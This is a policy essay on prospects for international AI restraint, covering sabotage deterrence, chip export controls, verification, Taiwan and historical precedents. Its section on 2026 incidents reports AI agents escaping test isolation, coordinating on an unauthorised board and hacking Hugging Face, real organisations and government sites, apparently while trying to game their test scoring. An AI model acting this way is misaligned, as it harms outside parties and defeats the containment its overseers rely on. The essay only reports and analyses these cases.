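Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a different kind of deterrence in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that no great power would let a rival take a decisive lead in AI, because the threatened state could sabotage the rival's project first. That state might begin by spying, then secretly damage a training run, attack the power supply, and finally bomb the data centre. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction,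 after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think the great powers are already in this situation.

They want governments to make these threats safer by saying in advance what would provoke an attack and by building data centres away from cities. They want to deter any state from trying to dominate the others, but they do not propose a general halt, and they want the United States to keep competing in AI.

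In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation question the comparison with nuclear weapons. Under mutual assured destruction, states threaten to retaliate for an attack that everyone would notice. A state sabotaging a rival's AI project would have to act before the danger arrived, on uncertain intelligence, and could start a war by doing so.

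Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that a state relying on intelligence about a rival could miss a breakthrough that came from a better algorithm, or attack because it mistook ordinary progress for one. The threat of attack doesn't have to be certain, because even a moderate chance of losing a data centre worth tens of billions of dollars would make a government cautious. But the government might respond by moving its chips underground or scattering them.

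This would make a treaty harder to verify. Inspections work best when most of the chips are in a few large buildings whose locations are known. Those buildings are also the easiest to bomb, which Scher and colleagues count as an advantage because it discourages violations. Military leaders asked to disclose the locations would see that vulnerability as a disadvantage.

### What other states could demand

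The United States and China have most of the world's AI chips, though nobody has a complete count. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, found that in March 2025 about 75 per cent of the computing power in its dataset was in the United States and 15 per cent in China, but the dataset covered only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputing power. Barnett warns that the number of chips in smaller countries is growing quickly. According to Fox News, Representative Gregory Meeks complained that in one month the Commerce Department had approved exports of tens of thousands of advanced chips, worth about $1 billion, to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia.

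The leading developers are also mostly American or Chinese. But France has Mistral, Canada has Cohere, and companies or state institutes in South Korea and the United Arab Emirates train their own models. These developers may not matter much while the United States and China are racing, but they would have a chance to catch up if both countries stopped.

Scher and colleagues expect nearly every country to join an agreement once the United States and China have. Only members could own large clusters or freely buy AI chips, and the two powers could also offer members security promises and access to existing AI. Countries that refused could face sanctions. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty offered a similar bargain, giving states access to peaceful nuclear technology if they agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons, and nearly every country eventually joined.

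India rejected the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as discriminatory because it let five states keep their weapons. India tested its own bomb, was sanctioned, and in 2008 won an exemption that let it buy nuclear technology without joining the treaty. It could raise the same objection to an AI treaty run by a council of the US and China, where other countries could join discussions by invitation but not vote. Security promises are also less credible than they used to be. In the 1990s, Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory in return for assurances about its borders from several countries, including Russia, which later invaded.

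Some smaller states could ask for a lot because they control part of the chip supply chain. The Netherlands makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, South Korea makes much of the memory, and Japan makes other chipmaking equipment. The draft's ban on research into better AI chips would cost them future sales, so they would want compensation or a say in the rules.

The United States, Japan and the Netherlands, which have the most important makers of chipmaking equipment, have struggled to coordinate their export rules even when they broadly agreed. A US House committee found that their companies legally sold $38 billion of this equipment to China in 2024, two-thirds more than in 2022, partly because the three countries' rules differed (Quartz's *China gets around U.S. chip export rules, lawmakers warn*). Some senators want a law to compel the Netherlands and Japan to match American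 restrictions. A global agreement would have to align the rules of many more countries.

Anyone can download open-weight models, so even a country with no leading developer can start from a strong model and train it further. A cluster of 16 H100s, which is permitted without being declared, would take about ten weeks to reach the draft's limit on such further training, and two years to reach its limit on training a new model. The cluster rule is therefore much weaker against modifying a downloaded model than against training one from scratch.

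### Chips that China buys, rents or smuggles

For several years the United States presumed that it would refuse licences to sell advanced AI chips to China. In January 2026 it began deciding case by case for chips up to about the level of the Nvidia H200 (Federal Register, 2026). Buyers must screen their own customers, and an independent US laboratory must test the chips. Jeffrey Kessler, the official responsible, said that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem," according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that issues the licences.

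On 19 November the House Foreign Affairs Committee published licensing records that are normally confidential. Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies asked to send 3.4 million chips to China, and the United States approved 879,000, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*. Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD accounted for 272,000 of the approved chips, or 31 per cent. The Pentagon lists all four as linked to the Chinese military.

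Most of these chips may never have reached China. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports that none had arrived by May, and that Kessler told the committee in July that shipments had begun but were very few. Nvidia says it has since stopped sending H200s. The applications suggest that Chinese companies wanted more chips than Treasury Secretary Bessent's remark about low orders implied, but Nvidia could have applied before it had firm buyers.

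An H200 does about as many calculations per second as an H100, so if all 879,000 chips had arrived, they would have been enough for about 55,000 clusters small enough to go undeclared under the draft treaty. Licensed chips are still easier to control than smuggled ones, because inspectors can use the licence to identify the buyer, as with Tencent's 150,000 chips.

Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad. Megaspeed supplied them with computing power from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia. The Commerce Department's November rule on remote access requires a licence when a data centre anywhere gives a Chinese company more than a threshold amount of computing power from American chips (National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026)). The threshold equals about 760 H100s, 47 times the draft treaty's cluster limit. Data centres already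 over the threshold have 90 days to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). The rule also restricts chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a higher risk of diversion.

Enforcement has been patchy. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that favours a tough line on China, pointed out in June that earlier guidance let companies keep using controlled equipment they had bought without a licence. It also objected that chipmakers had no new duty to check whether their orders were going to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad.

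Congress wants to go further, and some of its proposals would unintentionally help a future restraint regime. Senate bills would have the Commerce Department track exported chips, and inspectors could later use the same tracking to locate them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast HFAC Advances Chip Security Act* describes a House bill to protect exports better, which the committee's chairman, Brian Mast, said was "about winning the AI Arms Race." China is unlikely to trust tracking equipment that its rival designed for a race. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the company's chips contained hidden tracking or shutdown functions, which Nvidia denied.

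### Weaker alliances and a war over Taiwan

An agreement between two powers depends on each being able to persuade its allies to comply. In the 1970s, for example, South Korea dropped a secret nuclear weapons programme partly because Washington threatened to reconsider the alliance. If allies come to doubt that the United States would defend them, such threats become less effective, and those allies have more reason to want powerful AI of their own. Barnett expects the same problem if more countries stop siding clearly with either Washington or Beijing.

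The United States and China would keep some influence over other countries through the chip supply even if their alliances weakened, because hardly any country can build a frontier data centre without American-designed chips or Chinese substitutes. This influence depends on the two acting together. If only one refused to supply a country, that country could turn to the other.

Taiwan would complicate an agreement even in peacetime. Inspectors would need access to its chip factories, but China regards Taiwan as a province and would not accept it as a party to a treaty. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement used for Taiwan's nuclear reactors. Taiwan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but international inspectors visit its reactors under an agreement with the United States.

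A war over Taiwan would probably end any agreement. Barnett thinks even basic diplomacy would become impossible and both sides would want better AI in the hope of a decisive advantage. New START suggests inspections would end first, since Russia shut out American inspectors over a war in which the two countries weren't fighting each other directly. Limits on *using* a weapon sometimes survive war. Germany and Britain had both promised not to use poison gas first, and neither used it on the battlefield in the Second World War, largely for fear of retaliation. But both kept developing chemical weapons, and a halt to AI would have to stop development.

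A war might slow AI development for a while. If it closed Taiwan's chip factories, neither the United States nor China could replace most of its chips, and developers would have to train AI on those already in use. Governments would then build factories elsewhere as fast as they could, as both countries have already begun to do. After a ceasefire, inspectors would have more factories to watch and would have to look for chips that armed forces had hidden during the war.

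## How timing, incidents and failed attempts change the prospects

Events such as a war over Taiwan could suddenly change the prospects of restraint. An accident could make people more willing to accept it, and another ten years of investment could make it far more expensive. Supporters therefore have to decide when to act as well as what to ask for.

### Collingridge's dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge described this timing problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, governments could control it easily, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are obvious, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

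Collingridge recommended decisions that are easy to correct if they prove wrong, and he wanted societies to keep several options open. Genus and Stirling explain that he therefore preferred systems of many small units to a few very large ones. This advice works badly for AI. Huge data centres tie up a lot of money, but inspectors can find them, and a thousand small ones would be much harder to check.

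The dilemma rests on assumptions about timing, knowledge and power, according to *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010). The assumption about knowledge is doubtful for AI, because waiting may not reveal the danger in time. Barnett points out that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or how to measure whether a model could develop dangerous successors by itself. Governments might recognise a point of no return only after they had passed it. He concludes that they should act early, but because of the same ignorance they have little evidence to show sceptical voters.

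Control of a technology does not always come too late. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, argues that rich democracies have controlled many technological risks quite well since the 1970s, though usually after a delay. For example, governments let millions of dirty cars onto the roads before making carmakers clean them up. Delayed control works when the damage builds up gradually and people can repair it. If the danger is a superintelligence that nobody can switch off, governments would have no chance to correct their mistake afterwards.

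The article also counts civil aviation and nuclear power as successes, partly because competent organisations run a limited number of facilities with several layers of protection. Frontier training is similarly concentrated. But the article finds risks hardest to manage when the way they cause harm is newly discovered, or when a technology's capabilities are diffuse and poorly defined, and both are true of AI. It also cites research on fisheries, where nobody knows exactly how many fish a fleet can safely catch and political pressure pushes governments towards optimistic estimates. A government unsure how dangerous the next model will be would face the same pressure.

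### Which obstacles governments could reverse

Barnett rates how hard it would be to reverse each of fifteen developments that could prevent restraint. He considers five almost impossible to reverse, and all five are technical, such as better algorithms or the release of a catastrophically dangerous model. He is more hopeful about the political ones:

| Political obstacle | Rating | What Barnett offers in support |
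|---|---|---|
| Society's dependence on AI | Difficult | Visible costs of restraint grow as people rely on AI, though job losses or misuse could offset this |
| Influence of AI companies | Reversible | Nothing; he expects it to grow |
| Refusal of verification | Reversible | Leaders may accept inspections to avoid a race to catastrophe, and START is a precedent |
| Weak enforcement | Reversible | Leaders worried enough to stop would probably be worried enough to enforce |
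| Geopolitical change | Difficult | After a war, rivals would struggle to rebuild diplomatic channels |

Barnett gives no criterion for the ratings, such as how many years a reversal would take or who would have to agree to it. He partly argues for four of them but asserts the one for company influence without argument. Companies' political power can shrink, as when OpenAI's president withdrew a promised $25 million from the industry's main political network after employees objected. But the rating may still be right, because legislators would have to reduce that power over the opposition of the companies themselves.

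Dependence, or at least the part that comes from investment, may be easier to reverse than Barnett thinks, because AI chips lose most of their value within about six years. A refusal to allow verification may be harder to reverse. American and Russian inspectors stopped visiting each other's nuclear sites in 2020 and never went back, even though it takes only one leader's signature to readmit inspectors.

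An obstacle can be reversible and still do permanent damage. In Barnett's table, eight of the other fourteen developments cause or aggravate the refusal of verification, which can lead directly to the development of catastrophically dangerous models. He considers such models almost impossible to undo. If China or the United States refused inspections for five years and then agreed to them, these models might already exist. The refusal of verification could therefore be the most urgent of the five political obstacles, despite its mild rating.

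### How the obstacles combine

A restraint regime needs domestic laws, an agreement between rivals, inspections, rules that last and punishment for violations. Suppose that each has a 60 per cent chance and that they are independent. The chance of getting all five is

0.6⁵ ≈ 8 per cent.

But they are probably not independent. A disaster that frightened Congress would also frighten Beijing, and might make both more willing to admit inspectors. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance of such a shock. With it, each step has a 90 per cent chance, and without it 47 per cent. The average for each step is still about 60 per cent, but the chance of getting all five becomes

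0.3 × 0.9⁵ + 0.7 × 0.47⁵ ≈ 19 per cent.

These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured the chance of any step. They show why multiplying the steps' chances of success, as if they were independent, can make restraint look less likely than it is.

In this example, more than 90 per cent of the successes come after a shock, so preparing for one is especially valuable. If a ready-made inspection plan raised the chance of one step succeeding by nine percentage points after a shock, it would add almost six times as much to the chance of success as the same improvement without a shock.

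A shock might not help with every step. If it raised the three other steps to 90 per cent but left inspections and agreement with rivals at 47 per cent each, the chance of getting all five would be only about 6 per cent. Some shocks could make the international steps harder. For example, if each government blamed the other for an AI attack, both might pass strict laws at home and refuse foreign inspectors.

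### The incidents of 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during a hacking test broke into Hugging Face. The evaluation group METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to work out how the test would score them. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

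More incidents followed. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. Reuters reported a fourth case in September. Later that month OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites, the Associated Press reported. Meanwhile, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone.

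Legislators responded quickly. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported the first bill on 23 July, a week after Hugging Face's disclosure. *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents* (Sabin, 2026) described another from early September. The table shows the main federal measures that followed the attack or were already under way.

| Measure | What it would do | Would it limit training? |
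|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act, July | Let the government order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents | No |
| FRONTIER Act, first proposed in June | Require audits and incident reports, and allow emergency orders | Only if a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Gottheimer–Lawler bill, September | Set security standards for AI agents | No |
| Sanders–Casar bill, September | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI | Yes |
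| White House Accord, September | Have companies monitor themselves and hire auditors | No |
| American AI Security Act, November | Have the National Security Agency review powerful models before release | No |

The incidents did not cause all of this. Representatives Trahan and Obernolte were already working on the FRONTIER Act in June, before the attack, and Sanders had proposed stopping data-centre construction in March. The midterm elections also gave legislators a reason to introduce bills on a subject in the news. The attack probably strengthened some of these bills and surely got them more attention.

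Most of the bills deal with controlling AI systems or paying for the damage they do. That is a natural response to a break-in, which looks like a security failure. Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired a hearing on rogue AI on 30 September, summed up his view of liability as "if you break it, you pay for it." *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Altman declined to testify and that senators disagreed about whether slowing down would hand China the lead. A legislator would conclude that training itself had to stop only if she believed that better security could not keep up with more capable models.

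Coxon's resignation may have mattered more to some senators than the attack did. Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and the Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a safety bill in September. LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that people familiar with the talks said the resignation had largely prompted them. These sources are anonymous, but their account is plausible, because a senator can understand a man giving up his job more easily than a technical report on agents.

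By 4 December Congress had still passed none of the main proposals and had no clear consensus on what a final law should contain, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The share of Americans who thought AI was moving too fast was about the same in September as in February. The companies paused some work and then resumed most of it.

The president's policy hardly changed either. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains that his executive order of 2 June set up voluntary government access to new models for up to 30 days before wider release, and stated that it did not authorise compulsory licensing. The accord he signed in September, after the attack, was also voluntary. Even the bill for compulsory reviews would let companies release a model if the government missed its deadline.

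A scandal about China got a faster response from congressional leaders. In November, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged an affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. Within weeks, the Republican Speaker and the Democratic leader in the House both supported adding limits on chip exports to the annual defence bill, Lau and colleagues report. This was an unusually easy case because the export bills already existed and the defence bill had to pass. But it suggests that Congress responds to a shock most easily with measures it already wants.

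None of the incidents is known to have injured anyone, so they are weak evidence of how a disaster would affect politics. In July 1962 Americans learned that thalidomide, a sedative sold in Europe and elsewhere, had caused severe birth defects. Senator Estes Kefauver had spent about three years on a drug bill aimed largely at high prices, and opponents had greatly weakened it. By October Congress had unanimously passed a revived version that made companies prove their drugs worked but left out Kefauver's main measures on prices. Having a bill ready let Congress act quickly, but Kefauver could not control which parts passed.

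Some institutions are now better prepared for another AI incident. A new cross-party House caucus with more than two dozen members plans to assess the causes of serious failures and advise Congress on how to respond. If it works, at least some legislators will have considered what to do before the next incident happens.

### Whether to campaign for a halt

Leicht thinks campaigns for a pause will probably fail and make AI politics worse. He expects moderates to denounce the idea because doing so is an easy way to show that their own proposals are not hostile to technology or growth. Useful measures such as audits could then get caught in a fight over whether to stop AI altogether.

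Leicht is even more worried that a pause might pass in the wrong form. A coalition big enough to pass one would include people who care mainly about jobs, the environment or the power of technology companies. They have more political influence than people worried about extinction, so they would decide the details. With elections approaching, legislators would pass the domestic pause and promise a treaty later. Investment and researchers would move abroad, possibly to countries where voters have no say. He thinks the present situation is fortunate by comparison, since several private companies lead the field, democracies control most of the supply chain, and a chip shortage prevents sudden jumps in progress.

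The best reply to Leicht is that his two fears weaken each other. If a pause has almost no chance of passing, a badly designed one has almost no chance either, and the main drawback of campaigning is the harm to moderate proposals. There has been mild evidence against that harm since he wrote, as Democrats and Republicans backed bills on audits and shutdowns in the same months that Sanders promoted his ban. Leicht could answer that a bad pause would become likely after a disaster, when nobody has time to fix it. Supporters could reduce that danger by writing a bill that takes effect only when China accepts comparable limits, although their allies might drop the condition to win quickly.

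A campaign of the kind Leicht opposes has now begun. In the first week of December, AP reports, a group called Irreplaceable launched a seven-figure effort to halt all frontier development, modelled on the nuclear freeze campaign. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, argues that a pause would give a slow Congress time to write good laws. He also expects the no-limits position to collapse suddenly, though nobody can test that yet.

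Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, is more hopeful about restraint than Leicht. He considers political will the first and most important bottleneck, but thinks it could change dramatically as AI begins to transform people's lives. He cites the Allies' mobilisation of at least 60 million people in the Second World War. He also warns that assuming rivals will never cooperate can be self-fulfilling.

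He still expects international restraint to be very hard, for two reasons that are both technical and political. Researchers have estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of a paused leader's compute would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. A pause would probably slow this progress, but rivals could not easily check each other's research.

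The second reason is that ending a pause could expose how American models are built, because international evaluators would need to examine why a new model was safe before the United States could train it. American officials would assume that any Chinese evaluator would pass those methods to Beijing. Domestic evaluation is much easier, because companies can show their secrets to a national regulator that doesn't compete with them. Carlsmith therefore thinks pauses of a few years are more feasible than pauses of decades. He also worries that enforcing restraint could concentrate power in one country or help authoritarian states catch up.

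The strongest objection to Carlsmith's optimism is that a frightened government might mobilise to win the AI race rather than restrain it, much as the Allies mobilised to defeat an enemy. The Second World War still gives his optimism some support, because the United States and Britain cooperated with a Soviet Union they deeply distrusted. But they had a common enemy that was already attacking, and the alliance broke down soon after that enemy was defeated. Carlsmith responds to doubts about success by arguing that supporters should ask how much their efforts would raise the chance of it, even if that chance stays low.

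Barnett wants governments to preserve the option of a halt without deciding now whether to use it. They would track existing AI chips, require location devices in new ones, and encourage small buyers to rent computing power from large data centres. They would also keep chipmaking concentrated, fund ways to distinguish training from inference, and make developers report capabilities and incidents. The United States and China could start by telling each other where their main data centres are.

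Collingridge would have recognised this as keeping options open. Some of it is also politically easy because people want it for other reasons. Legislators who hope to beat China support chip tracking, and Leicht himself wants reporting and independent assessment.

A critic can reply that these measures preserve the technical means of restraint without making anyone willing to use them. A legislator who votes for chip tracking may feel she has dealt with the problem. Opponents of a halt also have a reason to resist anything that would make one easier, and chip tracking could help a government monitor its own citizens. Barnett's best defence is that political will can appear within weeks of a disaster, while reliable monitoring equipment may take years to develop. In the example with the shock, his measures would help most in the cases where restraint has a chance.

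Leicht and Barnett therefore disagree less about which laws to pass next than about what those laws are for. Both want governments to know more about AI development, but Leicht hopes this will make a pause unnecessary, while Barnett hopes it will make one possible.

### Two older cases of restraint

History books make restraint look rarer than it was, because weapons that nobody built leave few traces. Restraint is also easy to confuse with indifference. In the 1940s and 1950s the United States and the Soviet Union both worked on radiological weapons, which scatter radioactive material to poison an area. Samuel Meyer, Sarah Bidgood and William Potter describe in *Death Dust* (2020) how both countries lost interest because the material was difficult to make and handle and nuclear weapons seemed more useful. In 1979 the two governments jointly proposed a treaty banning radiological weapons.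 Negotiators never completed it, but both countries had given up the weapons anyway, without inspections.

AI is much harder to restrain than radiological weapons were. Those weapons had no commercial use, and their developers would have had to spend for years before they had anything to show. AI companies can sell each model they build and pay for the next with that income and money from enthusiastic investors.

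Japan's rulers restricted guns even after armies had used them extensively and effectively in the civil wars of the sixteenth century. After the Tokugawa family took power in 1603, its government controlled gunmaking by licensing gunsmiths and limiting their orders, as Noel Perrin recounts in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979). Later historians object that Japan never gave up guns altogether, since villagers kept many for hunting and protecting crops. But military firearms changed little for about two centuries.

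The government could do this because gunmaking was concentrated in a few places, the country was at peace, and no foreign power was threatening to invade. Chipmaking is similarly concentrated today, which gives governments a point of control. In 1853, however, the United States sent warships to demand that Japan open its ports, and within a few years Japan's rulers were buying modern weapons from abroad.
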